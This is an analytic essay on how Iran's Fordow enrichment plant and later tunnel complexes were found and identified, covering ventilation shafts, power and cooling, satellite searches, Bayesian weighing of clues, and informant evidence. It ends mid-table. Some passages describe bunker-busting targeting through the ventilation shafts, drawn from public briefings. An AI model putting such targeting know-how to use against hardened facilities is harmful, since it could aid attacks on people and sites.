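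Air could travel through the entrance tunnels, but then a collapsed entrance might suffocate everyone inside. A vertical shaft is shorter and keeps working if the entrances are blocked. But it can expose a secret plant, because it surfaces roughly above the rooms it serves, on a mountainside where there may be nothing else to see.

The size of the opening depends on how much air the plant needs. A hundred workers need about one cubic meter of fresh air per second, and if the air moves at 10 meters per second, a pipe 36 cm wide can carry it. Such a pipe is less than one pixel wide in a satellite image with a resolution of 50 cm. Clearing heat and fumes takes much more air. If Fordow's main hall has a volume of 26,000 cubic meters and fans replace the air four times an hour, the flow is

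26,000 × 4 / 3,600 ≈ 29 cubic meters per second.

At the same speed, this requires an opening of 2.9 square meters, or a round shaft about 1.9 m (roughly four pixels) across. An analyst might see it but could easily mistake it for something else. The construction work is much easier to spot, because crews may need a road up the mountain, heavy machinery and a pit wider than the finished shaft.

### When the shafts became visible

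The earliest dated picture of Fordow's shafts is from June 2008. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed it at a press conference on 26 June 2025 and described three holes, a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side (Iran Watch, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, 2025). *The Secret 15-Year Plan Behind US Strikes on Iran* (Morgan, 2025) reproduces a Pentagon poster with unclassified pictures showing two shafts under construction in 2008 and complete in 2009.

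The 2008 picture falls in the gap between the published commercial images of June 2007 and January 2009. The public learned of the shafts in 2009 from Jane's, whose analysts studied the GeoEye image of 26 September. Shankland (2009) reproduced their labels, which marked ventilation shafts and a possible auxiliary exit on the mountain, as well as a main entrance and two auxiliary access areas. According to Satellite Imaging Corporation, the shafts were small, round and nearly complete.

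The analysts at Jane's were looking at a site that three governments had just identified as an enrichment plant. Amateurs were searching for the same features, and one commenter on Ogle Earth (2009) wrote that there had to be ventilation shafts somewhere, along with a big power substation. That was sensible reasoning about a site already identified as an enrichment plant, but an analyst trying to discover a secret plant has to infer the plant from such features. Shafts alone are weak evidence, because mines, road tunnels and military shelters have them too. Iran's claim that the site started out as a shelter would also explain the shafts.

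No public account says the shafts helped reveal the site. If American agencies had the June 2008 picture at the time, they could have seen the shafts while still unsure what Iran was building. The shafts might then have suggested that people or machines would be working inside, but no official has said so. Albright and colleagues' account of how suspicion grew mentions satellite images of work in late 2007 and probable human intelligence (information from people with access to the secret), but not the shafts.

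### Concealment

*Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* (Cotovio and Lendon) reports that crews at Fordow were still excavating what experts believe was a ventilation shaft in 2009, and that more recent images show it concealed and camouflaged. The Institute for Science and International Security found a second structure on the other side of the mountain ridge. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) says this structure was visible only briefly in late 2009, while Iran was installing it, before earth covered it.

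By late 2009 concealment could no longer keep the plant secret, but it could still hide the places where a bomb would do the most damage. It failed to do so because satellite companies had already photographed the construction and kept the images. After the strike of June 2025, the Institute laid captured Iranian plans and old images over a new one in Google Earth and matched the bomb holes to both structures. An owner who wants to hide a shaft has to cover the work while crews are still digging, before the first satellite photographs it.

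Over several days before the June 2025 strike, Iran put protective concrete caps over the two shafts that supplied air to the plant and carried away its exhaust, according to Rosenberg's *US strike on Iran's Fordow nuclear facility succeeded as planned*. TWZ's *Everything We Just Learned About The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Strikes* notes that the caps would also have kept out soldiers. A solid cap blocks air as well, so unless the plant had other ducts, it was probably not operating normally by then.

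### The shafts as targets in 2025

The main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 m underground. Cotovio and Lendon cite a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, that puts the reach of the largest American bunker-buster, the GBU-57, at about 60 m. A single bomb dropped on solid rock would therefore have stopped well short of the halls. A bomb dropped down a shaft would have had less rock to get through, because Iran had already removed much of it.

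Caine said the United States aimed six bombs at each of two shafts. The first bomb at each shaft was to break off the concrete cap. The next four were to enter the shaft at more than 1,000 feet (300 m) per second and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a reserve in case an earlier one failed. He said all the bombs went where intended and most of the damage came from blast and pressure moving through the open tunnels.

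The evidence for what happened underground is weaker than the evidence for where the bombs landed. Commercial images show six holes in two groups of three, which fits repeated hits on two points. They don't show how deep the bombs went, and Caine based his account of the damage on modeling. *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites* (Barrett and Couts) cites the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who suggested that the bombs probably did not have to reach the halls, because a large enough shock wave nearby could wreck the equipment and weaken the structure. The shafts are a better target than the surrounding rock whether the bombs have to reach the halls or only explode near them.

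Outside analysts could not at first tell what the second target was, even though they had the plans and years of images and knew what the plant was for. In June 2025, Albright and Faragasso identified the first target as a ventilation shaft, or something more elaborate, that led to a central hallway between the two main halls. They called the second an unknown service structure above the south end of the centrifuge hall. In November, after Caine's press conference, Albright and colleagues called both ventilation shafts. An analyst in 2008 without the plans would have had a harder time identifying the second structure.

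The ventilation shafts now help analysts monitor the site. Albright and colleagues point out that Iran would have to rebuild or repair the ventilation before using the plant again, and such work would be hard to hide because many analysts are watching the mountain.

### Power and cooling

Each centrifuge has an electric motor that must keep it spinning at a very steady speed. A sudden loss of power can damage the centrifuges as they slow down out of control, as Albright and Faragasso think happened at Natanz when Israel destroyed its electrical equipment in June 2025. A plant therefore needs transformers to reduce the high voltage of the incoming supply, and usually backup generators. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat. Water piped past the equipment carries the heat away, and chillers (large refrigeration machines) cool the water again. The easiest place to release the heat is the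 open air.

The IAEA reported that when inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009, Iran had already put up a utilities building that contained transformers and water chillers. Inside the plant, the water pipes, electrical cables and cabinets were in place but not yet connected. Cotovio and Lendon report that images from 2009 show a large, completed support structure outside the mountain. Barrett and Couts describe an oblong white building that probably provides services such as air-conditioning and backup power. These may all be the same building, but none of the accounts links them.

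Satellite images reveal little about a utilities building if its roof hides the machinery. At Natanz in 2025 the machinery was in the open, and Albright and colleagues counted at least 19 chillers that Iran had scattered around the complex in late August and early September, probably to protect them from another attack. They concluded that the enrichment halls were not running, since running halls would have needed the cooling. At Fordow in 2009, inspectors on the ground identified the transformers and chillers. Even if an analyst had recognized them from space, the analyst could not have concluded that they served centrifuges, because a factory or a large military headquarters might need the same equipment.

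No public source reports that the utilities building led to the plant's discovery. Heat from the centrifuges couldn't have led to it either, because Iran had not installed any centrifuges by October 2009. Western agencies found Fordow before it began operating, so the case doesn't show whether they could have detected its power use or waste heat. This limits the comparison with a data center, which might go undetected during construction but be detected once it is running.

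There is no public evidence that power lines revealed the plant either. DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, told an IAEA meeting in September 2012 that someone had used explosives to cut the power lines from Qom to Fordow on 17 August. His statement shows that the plant drew power from Qom three years after its exposure, but not when Iran built the lines or whether anyone had noticed them before 2009.

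New power lines would not necessarily have looked suspicious, because the site was on a military base that would have needed some electricity anyway. Iran could also have buried a cable for the last stretch. The plant was small and its transformers were in the utilities building, so it may not have needed the big substation that the Ogle Earth commenter expected. Its electrical load was modest by industrial standards, which would also have made a new connection less conspicuous.

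The power supply was still one of the plant's weak points. Before the American strike, David Albright, the president of the Institute, told Cotovio and Lendon that Israel could probably destroy the tunnel entrances and the ventilation system. If Israel also cut off the electricity, he said, it would be months before the plant could really operate. The United States did not strike the white support building. Joseph Rodgers, a nuclear analyst at CSIS, took this as a sign that the Americans wanted to destroy the plant rather than shut it down temporarily.

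### The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's study

At the same press conference, Caine described the work of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that specializes in deeply buried targets. He said that in 2009 one of its officers saw photographs and highly classified intelligence about a major construction project in the mountains of Iran, and was assigned to study the site with the intelligence agencies. A colleague soon joined him, and the two worked on Fordow for more than 15 years.

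According to Caine's account in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), the first officer studied the geology, the weather, the discarded rock, and the construction materials and their origins. He also examined the ventilation and exhaust shafts, the electrical and environmental control systems, and every piece of equipment that went in or came out.

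The officer started with a location that the intelligence agencies had given him, so this is not a list of the clues that exposed Fordow. According to TIME, the CIA had known of the site for about three years. His job was to work out how to destroy it, and the same traces help with that. Discarded rock can show how hard the mountain is, and so how far a bomb will penetrate. The construction materials help an engineer estimate how strong the tunnel linings are, and the shafts offer a way in. Caine called this work "weaponeering", which means choosing a bomb and fuze to produce a particular effect on a target.

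Caine said that the officer watched the Iranians dig out the plant, but they had probably removed most of the rock by September 2009, so the officer must have seen much of the digging in older images. Caine also said that the two men knew "from the very first days" what the site was for. This is plausible, because American agencies became highly confident early in 2009 that it was a covert nuclear facility, and the officer had access to their intelligence. Knowing the site's purpose does not mean that he could have worked it out from the shafts and cables.

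Caine also suggested that the two officers' work led to the GBU-57. TWZ points out that their agency had been developing the bomb for years before 2009, although Fordow later strongly influenced its design. The press conference was a response to the leak of an early intelligence report that the strike had done little damage, so Caine had a reason to stress how thorough the preparation had been. He gave no examples of what the officers had learned from a particular cable or load of equipment, so outsiders can't tell how much of their knowledge came from satellite images and how much from other intelligence.

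Someone studying a known site can also use traces that would be nearly useless in a search of every hillside in Iran. A faint circle two meters wide may mean a great deal to an analyst who knows there is a centrifuge hall underneath. The analyst can also request new images from better angles and compare them with reports from other sources. The agencies had no such knowledge of Fordow in 2006, and a missile battery in the open was much easier to notice than an air shaft.

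## Why images could not show what the tunnels were for

Detecting a hidden facility means finding out that somebody is building or running something at a particular place, while identifying it means establishing what the place is for. American intelligence agencies knew about the site at Fordow for about three years before they became confident that it was a nuclear plant. A facility's purpose can also be known before its location, as with the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but the IAEA still can't locate exactly.

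### What a centrifuge hall shows from above

Some nuclear facilities are fairly easy to recognize from space. A large power reactor usually stands under a heavy concrete dome and gives off about twice as much heat as it turns into electricity, often through cooling towers. A centrifuge hall, by contrast, is a long room full of upright machines, and it uses little power for an industrial plant. The uranium gas inside the machines is at a much lower pressure than the air outside them, so a small leak mostly lets air in rather than uranium out. Iran built the main halls at Natanz in open pits, and satellites photographed them before they were buried, but the halls at Fordow were under rock from the start.

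Jeffrey Lewis warned readers in Arms Control Wonk's *Qom Enrichment Facility Roundup* (2009) not to expect overt nuclear signatures in images of the plant. He wrote that it would "just look suspicious" from outside. Barzashka (2009) pointed out in *The Qom Uranium Enrichment Facility* that the published images showed only tunnel entrances in a mountain, and that she and her colleagues had found many more such entrances in the area with Google Earth. Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute) estimated that Iran had hundreds of such military tunnels.

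According to Barzashka, the amount of explosive Iran had used would indicate roughly how large the tunnel was, and the power lines would indicate roughly how much energy it used. Neither would distinguish centrifuges from other machinery of similar size and power demand. An informant or an intercepted message might, and she concluded that without other sources there was no way to know that a particular tunnel would house centrifuges.

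American officials said much the same. One told reporters on 25 September 2009 that at a very early stage of construction, a facility like this "could have multiple ...", and that the government had wanted to wait until construction was far enough along to match Iran's intent. Inter Press Service took these remarks to suggest that the American charge rested on an assumption about intent rather than on visible evidence. That is probably right about the early images, but a government can have good evidence of intent from other sources.

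Even a picture from inside the halls would not have proved whether the plant was meant for reactor fuel or weapons. Barzashka explained that engineers pipe a cascade differently for reactor fuel than for weapon-grade uranium. However, operators can run the same uranium through a fuel cascade several times until they have bomb material. An inspector can therefore be certain that a site is an enrichment plant and still be unsure what its owner intends.

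### The search of September 2009

When the three governments exposed the plant, they announced what Iran was building but did not publish the coordinates, which accidentally tested whether outside analysts could find it. The American talking points on Iran Watch placed the site only "at Qom". The New York Times reported that it was inside a mountain near the city, and AP's *New Iran uranium enrichment site raises concerns* (2009) described a heavily guarded, unfinished underground facility in arid mountains. Some details were misleading. Lewis noted press reports that the plant was about 100 miles from Tehran, but it is only about 60 miles away in a straight line.

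Even a vague tip narrowed the search a lot. The area within 40 km of Qom is about 5,000 square kilometers, or 0.3 percent of Iran.

The blog Ogle Earth began searching the same day in Google Earth, which has a layer showing where DigitalGlobe has taken images. Most of the images belong to long strips, and the blog assumed that a small isolated one was probably a special order from somebody curious about that spot. Two areas around Qom had such images year after year. One was a missile test site with no mountain nearby, and the other was a mountain 35 km north-northwest of the city, where two wide parallel roads ran straight into the rock. The method was clever because it used the suspicions of people who might know more, but it led to the wrong mountain.

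Also on 25 September, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) proposed two candidates, both tunnel complexes in military compounds 30 to 40 km from Qom and about 22 km apart. The western one was the mountain the blogger had favored. The Institute had an image of it from August 2009 and one of the eastern site from January 2009. When Ogle Earth compared these with images from about four years earlier, the eastern site showed extensive new construction and the western one little outward change, so the blogger switched to the eastern site.

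GeoEye photographed the eastern site on 26 September. The next day, the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge Site Near Qom, Iran* (2009) called it the most likely location. The Institute had the right site, but on 28 September its *Suspected Qom Enrichment Plant Site Imagery Overlay by Ogle Earth* (2009) still described it only as the most likely candidate.

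Recent construction distinguished the two sites, but it was useful evidence only because officials had said the plant was unfinished. If Iran had finished the plant in 2004 and quietly started running it, the same comparison could have led analysts to the wrong mountain.

The final choice was not that impressive, since a coin toss would have picked the right one of two candidates half of the time. Narrowing the candidates to two was harder, and relied mostly on the tip. Two was also an undercount, as readers of Ogle Earth soon pointed to more tunnels in a hill just east of the blogger's site and to others on the Revolutionary Guards' base.

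DigitalGlobe had photographed the works at Fordow eight months before the disclosure, but no outside analyst is known to have picked out the plant from that image without the tip. With the tip, outside analysts had the right site on a list within a day. But they were looking for a place that fitted a purpose they already knew, so their success is little evidence that images could have revealed the purpose. Two searches had selected the western tunnels because they looked suspicious, and those tunnels were not the plant. Lewis wrote that until a government or the IAEA confirmed the location, outsiders were "just guessing".

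### How far one clue goes

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a tip helps a search. Suppose Iran has 300 military tunnels and exactly one contains a secret enrichment plant. An analyst who picks a tunnel at random has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding the plant, or odds of 1 to 299.

Now the analyst notices a clue at the tunnel, such as digging on a large scale. Suppose the plant is certain to show this clue and a fifth of the other tunnels show it too, so that it is five times likelier at the plant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

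odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue | plant) / P(clue | other tunnel) = (1/299) × (1/0.2) = 5/299.

Odds of 5 to 299 are a probability of 5/304, or 1.6 percent. Counting tunnels gives the same answer, because about 60 ordinary tunnels show the clue along with the one plant, so a tunnel with the clue has about a 1 in 61 chance of being the plant. The clue makes the tunnel about five times as likely to be the plant, but it is still almost certainly something else.

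Further clues of the same strength multiply the odds by five each time, as long as they are independent.

| Clues seen | Ordinary tunnels that would show them all | Chance that the tunnel is the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 12 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 91% |

The analyst needs four such clues before the tunnel is more likely than not to be the plant. Stronger clues help, but two clues that are each ten times as likely at the plant as at another tunnel still raise the chance to only 25 percent.

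Independence means that, among ordinary tunnels, seeing one clue doesn't make another more likely. Clues in satellite images often aren't independent. A missile battery, a double fence and a reinforced portal may all be there because the military values the site. If the same 60 ordinary tunnels have all three, an analyst who sees all three should put the chance at 1.6 percent, not 29 percent.

In September 2009, a reader of Ogle Earth matched a picture on the website of the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera to the eastern site near Qom. The picture was a low-resolution copy of the Institute's own image, so treating it as separate support for the site would count the same evidence twice.

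If an analyst knows from a tip that the plant is in one of two tunnels, the clue that brought the chance that a tunnel holds the plant to 1.6 percent in the nationwide search raises it from 50 to 83 percent. The Institute was in roughly this position once it had its two candidates.

Intelligence agencies can also start from a shortlist. Joshua Pollack's *Parallel Fuel Cycles, Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) cites a New York Times report that the November 2007 American intelligence estimate listed more than a dozen suspect locations in Iran. If there were 13 locations and one was the plant, each started with a 7.7 percent chance of being the plant, which is as high a chance as two clues give in the table.

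Evidence from inside the program can be much stronger than anything in an image. If a purchase order is 1,000 times more likely to turn up for the plant than for an ordinary tunnel, finding one raises the chance that a tunnel is the plant from 0.3 to 77 percent. But informants and exile groups sometimes name the wrong tunnel. If they falsely report one ordinary tunnel in a hundred, a report is at most 100 times more likely for the plant than for an ordinary tunnel, and can raise the chance to only about 25 percent.

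Requiring many clues can also rule out a real plant, because it may lack some of them. If a plant has an 80 percent chance of showing each of five independent clues, it will show all five about a third of the time. The example also assumes that a secret plant exists. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, the probability that a site with four clues is the plant falls from 68 percent to 51 percent.

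### Pickaxe Mountain

Analysts have far better images of Pickaxe Mountain than they had of Fordow. In July 2020 a fire, probably sabotage, damaged a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. Iran announced that it would build a larger hall inside a nearby mountain, and it began digging that year about 2 km south of the enrichment plant. Analysts therefore know where the site is and have good reason to think it is nuclear, but they don't know which nuclear work Iran intends to do there or whether any has started. According to Norman, Peled and Ward (2026), in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, Iran has given the IAEA no access and has told it nothing about the site's purpose except, in 2021, that it planned nuclear activities there.

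CSIS considers three uses likely. Iran could be building the assembly hall it announced. It could be adding an enrichment plant, perhaps to enrich its 60 percent uranium to weapon grade. Or it could be moving in weapons-related work, such as the uranium metallurgy and chemical conversion it used to do at Isfahan. Albright (2026) judged in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain* that the space was probably large enough for an enrichment plant and for making bomb components out of uranium metal. The complex could also serve more than one of these uses.

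Experts have disagreed even about how fast the work was going. Rodgers's *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* compares images from 30 June and 30 September 2025. He counted two portals in the east, two in the west and one in the south. Crews had extended one eastern and one western portal and were covering both with gravel and sand. A wall now surrounded the site. Rodgers concluded that Iran had stepped up construction since the American strikes of June 2025. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that a joint investigation by the Washington Post and PBS Frontline also found increased activity.

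Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, examined the same months and saw neither an expansion nor an acceleration. In late March 2025, before the strikes, the wall was complete except for some portions on the western side. They thought the tunnels were nearly finished because construction materials sat on part of the eastern spoil pile, where crews would have dumped rock if they were still doing much digging.

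The Institute has the better argument here. Two images show how much Iran built between the dates they were taken, but an analyst cannot tell whether the pace has changed without an earlier interval to compare. The radar series CSIS published in September 2026 also fits the Institute's view fairly well. It shows heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, then a quieter period until January 2026, apart from some changes in late 2025.

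The increase in 2026 is much clearer. The Jerusalem Post reported that in February the Institute saw a rush to protect the tunnels against air attack. Ynet's *Satellite images reveal suspicious activity at secret Iranian site* reports that soil blocked both eastern entrances by 22 April, and that the Institute's experts thought Iran might have hidden valuable equipment inside. CSIS found more activity on the roads in 2026 than ever before. Radar reflections from hard surfaces increased while the area of bare soil shrank, which suggests paving and traffic rather than new digging. Images from July and August showed that Iran had raised and reinforced the portals. The tunnels bend just behind them, so a missile can't fly straight in.

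None of this helps much in distinguishing the three uses, because Iran would want walls and strong portals for any of them. If such a wall is equally likely under all three, an analyst who gave enrichment a 30 percent chance before seeing the wall should still give it 30 percent afterward.

The same difficulty affects the most specific claim about the site. According to Norman and colleagues, Israeli intelligence concluded that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the June 2025 war. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but it doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing, security inside the perimeter had not increased, and only construction vehicles and equipment were visible. Albright also judged in July 2026 that the facility was not operating. Both assessments are compatible with the Israeli claim, because stored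 centrifuges need no cooling and a truck carrying them may look like any other truck.

CSIS's analysts think Iran "likely" built the site as a safe haven for its nuclear program, according to Israel Hayom's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress expands*. That is a reasonable reading of a hardened complex next to Natanz, and it fits all three uses. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, correctly said in September 2025 that satellite images could not show what was happening there. He called for inspectors to verify it, but his government was keeping them out.

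The US government may know more than outsiders do. President Trump said in September 2026 that "we know everybody that's moving" at the site. In late November he said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). The work may have slowed since the August CSIS images, or he may not have been counting construction as activity.

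An older tunnel complex inside the same wall shows how long a site's purpose can remain unknown. The Institute spotted the complex in 2007 from its unfinished roads, and Albright and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Iran had never given a reason for it. It appeared dormant for more than a decade before Iran slowly reactivated it around 2020. In August 2025, crews were reinforcing its entrances with thick concrete slabs and burying them in soil. The Institute suspects that Iran may have moved enriched uranium there from Natanz during the war. A satellite photographed a truck leaving the area on the morning of 18 June 2025, but the Institute has no image of a transfer.

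### The new tunnels at Behjatabad

In late November 2026, the Institute drew attention to another tunnel complex, near Behjatabad in central Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* reports that crews began clearing land there between 7 and 12 December 2025. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show a truck, but they come every few days, which narrowed the start date to a five-day window, compared with twelve months at Fordow.

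Cook reports that a new road appeared in January 2026, an eastern tunnel was taking shape by April, and a western one was visible about two months later. An image from 24 November showed at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and what looked like a storage area for explosives. Iran had also started on a security barrier that will probably enclose 12,000 acres, or nearly 50 square kilometers.

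The Institute thinks the site could serve several military purposes, including missiles or other major weapons systems, and has not ruled out a nuclear one. Behjatabad is halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, 62 km from each. This would be convenient for a nuclear plant, but it is weak evidence because Iran also has military sites in the region. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American research organization, thought the location and the shape of the entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases. He told Cook it was too early to say what the site was for.

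## How the tunnels were identified as an enrichment plant

Satellite images could show that Iran was building something important under the mountain near Qom, but not that it was an enrichment plant. Western intelligence agencies identified it from informants, intercepted messages and signs of the equipment Iran was installing. No government has published this evidence. The public record consists of official statements, press reports based on anonymous officials, and a few later interviews, and these disagree on several important dates.

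### The search for a second plant

Because inspectors were watching Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, American officials expected Iran to build another one in secret. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), the transcript of a press briefing on 25 September, one official called this "the obvious option" for Iran. The official said American and allied agencies had looked for such a plant for several years and had found one.

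Analysts were looking for a plant big enough to make material for one bomb a year but small enough to hide, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). This expectation helped them choose which sites to watch, but being sure that a secret plant existed could also have led them to mistake an ordinary military tunnel for one. American analysts had made that kind of mistake in Iraq.

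Officials have given at least three dates for when they first took an interest in the site. International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*, a Washington Post article from October 2009, reports that intelligence officials had studied the site since at least 2004. According to TIME, the CIA noticed it in 2006, when the anti-aircraft battery arrived. Other officials told the Washington Post in September 2009 that they had learned of the facility by early 2007.

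These dates may mark different stages of the same process. The tunnel entrances were visible from space by June 2004, so the agencies could have had the site on a list of military tunnels by then, watched it more closely from 2006 and begun to suspect a nuclear purpose in 2007. None of the three dates is when anyone knew the site was an enrichment plant.

### What the exile group said about Qom

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had exposed Natanz, was the first to claim publicly that tunnels near Qom had a nuclear purpose. On 20 December 2005 Mohammad Mohaddessin, who chaired its foreign affairs committee, told a press conference in Paris that Iran was hiding nuclear work in tunnels at at least 14 sites near Tehran, Isfahan and Qom. According to the group's report *Iran Hides Nuclear Facilities* (2005), he said Iran used the tunnels for research centers, workshops,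 nuclear equipment and command centers, but the report does not mention an enrichment plant.

After the 2009 disclosure, the National Council of Resistance of Iran said it had revealed the Qom site four years earlier. *Iranian Resistance Unveiled Mullahs' Nuclear Site at Qom in 2005* (2009) quotes Mohaddessin as saying that one complex was "near Qom close to the salt lake" and had been under construction since 2000. There are salt lakes both north and east of Qom and more than one set of tunnels north of the city, so the description fits Fordow but does not uniquely identify it. The date is a little early, since the first digging in the IAEA's images dates from 2002.

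The group also made the implausible claim that Iran had lined the tunnels with lead to contain radiation and defeat environmental sampling. Uranium gives off little radiation that can get through a steel pipe. Inspectors who take samples look for dust that leaves a plant in the air or on people's clothes, and a lead lining would not stop that dust.

The claim got little attention at the time. Star-Bulletin's *Iran is shielding nuclear efforts in tunnel mazes* (2010), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that some Western experts thought the group exaggerated and others distrusted it because it wanted to overthrow the Iranian government. Iraqi dissidents had also just misled the United States about Iraq's weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA until late 2009, said his inspectors had followed up whatever the group gave them and "a lot of it was bogus". Frank Pabian, then at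 Los Alamos National Laboratory, replied that the group was right about Iran's secret sites 90 percent of the time. The two men may have been judging different things, since a group with sources among construction workers could locate the tunnels correctly but be mistaken about their contents.

Inspectors visited a few of the tunnels at Isfahan but did not go to Qom, because the site was on a military base and the IAEA could not demand access without strong evidence of suspicious activity. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency reportedly knew about the site for several years before 2009 but could not find out what was inside.

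It is unclear how much the exile group helped Western intelligence. The Sunday Times listed Iranian dissidents among the sources for the case against Fordow. But if American officials were already studying the site in 2004, the 2005 press conference can't have led them to it.

By coincidence, the group held another press conference on 24 September 2009, the day before the three governments exposed Fordow. It named two sites in and near Tehran where it said Iran was developing explosives for a nuclear bomb. The State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to all American embassies, instructed diplomats to say that neither was the Qom site.

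### An "enigma site"

Albright and colleagues report that Britain, France, Israel and the United States had known of the tunnels for many years but called them an "enigma site" because they could not agree on what the tunnels were for. An American counterterrorism official told TIME that analysts had considered several alternatives. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told the magazine that some analysts warned the site might be a decoy, meant to hold Western attention while Iran built the real plant elsewhere.

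Jacquard was not an official, so his account is secondhand, but the suspicion was reasonable. A tunnel, a fence and a missile battery make a fairly cheap decoy, but filling the tunnel with centrifuge piping would make it much more expensive. To rule out a decoy, analysts therefore needed evidence from inside the tunnels rather than more pictures of the outside.

In late 2007 one of the four allies saw new work at the site in satellite images and became more suspicious that the site was nuclear. Albright and colleagues cite a November 2010 interview with a senior American official for this, but do not name the ally or describe the work. The date fits Iran's statement that the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) took over the site in the second half of 2007, and a new owner might well have started a different kind of work. But the yards had been full of building materials since June,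 so the ally may only have been late to notice changes that were already visible.

Another ally then built on this information, "likely via human intelligence". Albright and colleagues give no source for this step, and the word "likely" suggests that they inferred it. The missing source is unfortunate because this may well be when the agencies first learned something that no satellite could have shown them.

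### Informants, intercepts and computers

Several press reports also mention informants. A senior intelligence official told reporters on 25 September 2009 that Western agencies had "excellent access" and multiple independent sources. The New York Times took this to mean that spies had penetrated the site. Another Times article cited officials who said outright that there had been several human sources.

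The most specific claim comes from Ben-Yishai's *British agent exposed true purpose of Qom reactor*. He reported that an agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had revealed the plant's purpose, that Iran had then exposed the agent, and that another Western agency had matching information. His story resembles the sequence in Albright and colleagues, in which one ally built on another's findings. But he did not say who told him, so his report is weak evidence on its own.

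The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the sources were independent. Suppose the agencies had a shortlist of 13 sites, exactly one of which was the secret plant, and an informant was 100 times more likely to identify a site as the plant if it was the plant than if it wasn't. One report about Fordow would raise the chance that it was the plant from 7.7 percent to 89 percent. A second report that was independent and equally reliable would raise it to 99.9 percent. But if two agencies were unknowingly using the same informant, the chance would stay at 89 percent. Agencies that share information, as these did, have to avoid counting the same informant twice.

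Intercepted communications gave the agencies the planned number of centrifuges, about 3,000, according to the International Reporting Project article. It also reports that the CIA and allied services ran joint eavesdropping operations and learned how much electricity the plant would use. Its sources were anonymous officials, some of them retired, but the number of centrifuges can be checked against what inspectors later found. American officials announced the number on 25 September, four days after Iran sent the IAEA a letter that contained almost no details. Inspectors first entered the plant a month later and found that Iran was building it for about 3,000 centrifuges.

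No one could have obtained such an accurate figure from the spoil pile. An analyst might have guessed it by working out how many centrifuges it takes to make one bomb a year, but would have needed some luck to get it right. The figure is probably the best public evidence that the agencies had information from inside the project.

The agencies seem to have known less about the centrifuges. According to the American talking points for the disclosure, the government did not know which type Iran would use. Officials told the New York Times that it was the P-1, the old Pakistani design on which Iran based its IR-1. The October Washington Post article reported that Iran planned to use a model twice as fast, which would have allowed two to three bombs a year. Iran told the inspectors that it would install IR-1s. A complete set of plans would presumably have shown which model Iran intended to use,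 so either the agencies had only part of the design or they chose not to reveal everything they knew.

The evidence that hacking helped identify the site is weaker. Jacquard told TIME that doubts about the site faded as the allies shared information and the Americans combined it with what they were learning "through the infiltration of Iranian computers". None of the officials quoted in these accounts confirms that hackers learned anything about Fordow. The New York Times reports that American agencies broke into Iranian networks in 2007, but that what they found concerned the design of a nuclear warhead. Jacquard may have known about a separate operation, or he may have mistakenly connected the 2007 one to Fordow.

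### High confidence in 2009

CIA director Leon Panetta told TIME that he first heard about the site in January 2009, during the change of administration. After his confirmation, the agency spent months "trying to get better intel". It also carried out covert operations in the area, but he declined to describe them. His account implies that the case was still incomplete when he arrived.

Evidence about equipment convinced the U.S. government that the tunnels were meant for an enrichment plant. Its *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, an unclassified sheet prepared for the disclosure, attributes the government's high confidence to evidence that accumulated "earlier this year" (2009). It says Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges at that time. Albright and colleagues, citing a briefing Albright received on 25 September, list the equipment as cascade piping, measuring equipment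 and perhaps the sections where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

The equipment in a centrifuge hall is far more distinctive than a tunnel or a transformer. The hall has long rows of identical mounts, with pipes alongside to carry the feed, the enriched gas and the depleted gas. It also has cold traps, which freeze the uranium hexafluoride so that operators can collect it. Hardly any other kind of plant needs this combination, and it matches what the inspectors found in October.

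Officials told the New York Times that they "saw" equipment going into the plant in the spring. A satellite might photograph crates at a tunnel entrance, but not pipes on the floor of a hall 80 m underground. To know what was in the crates, the agencies would have needed an informant, a document or an intercepted message.

The accounts differ on when the agencies became confident.

| Date | Account | Basis |
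|---|---|---|
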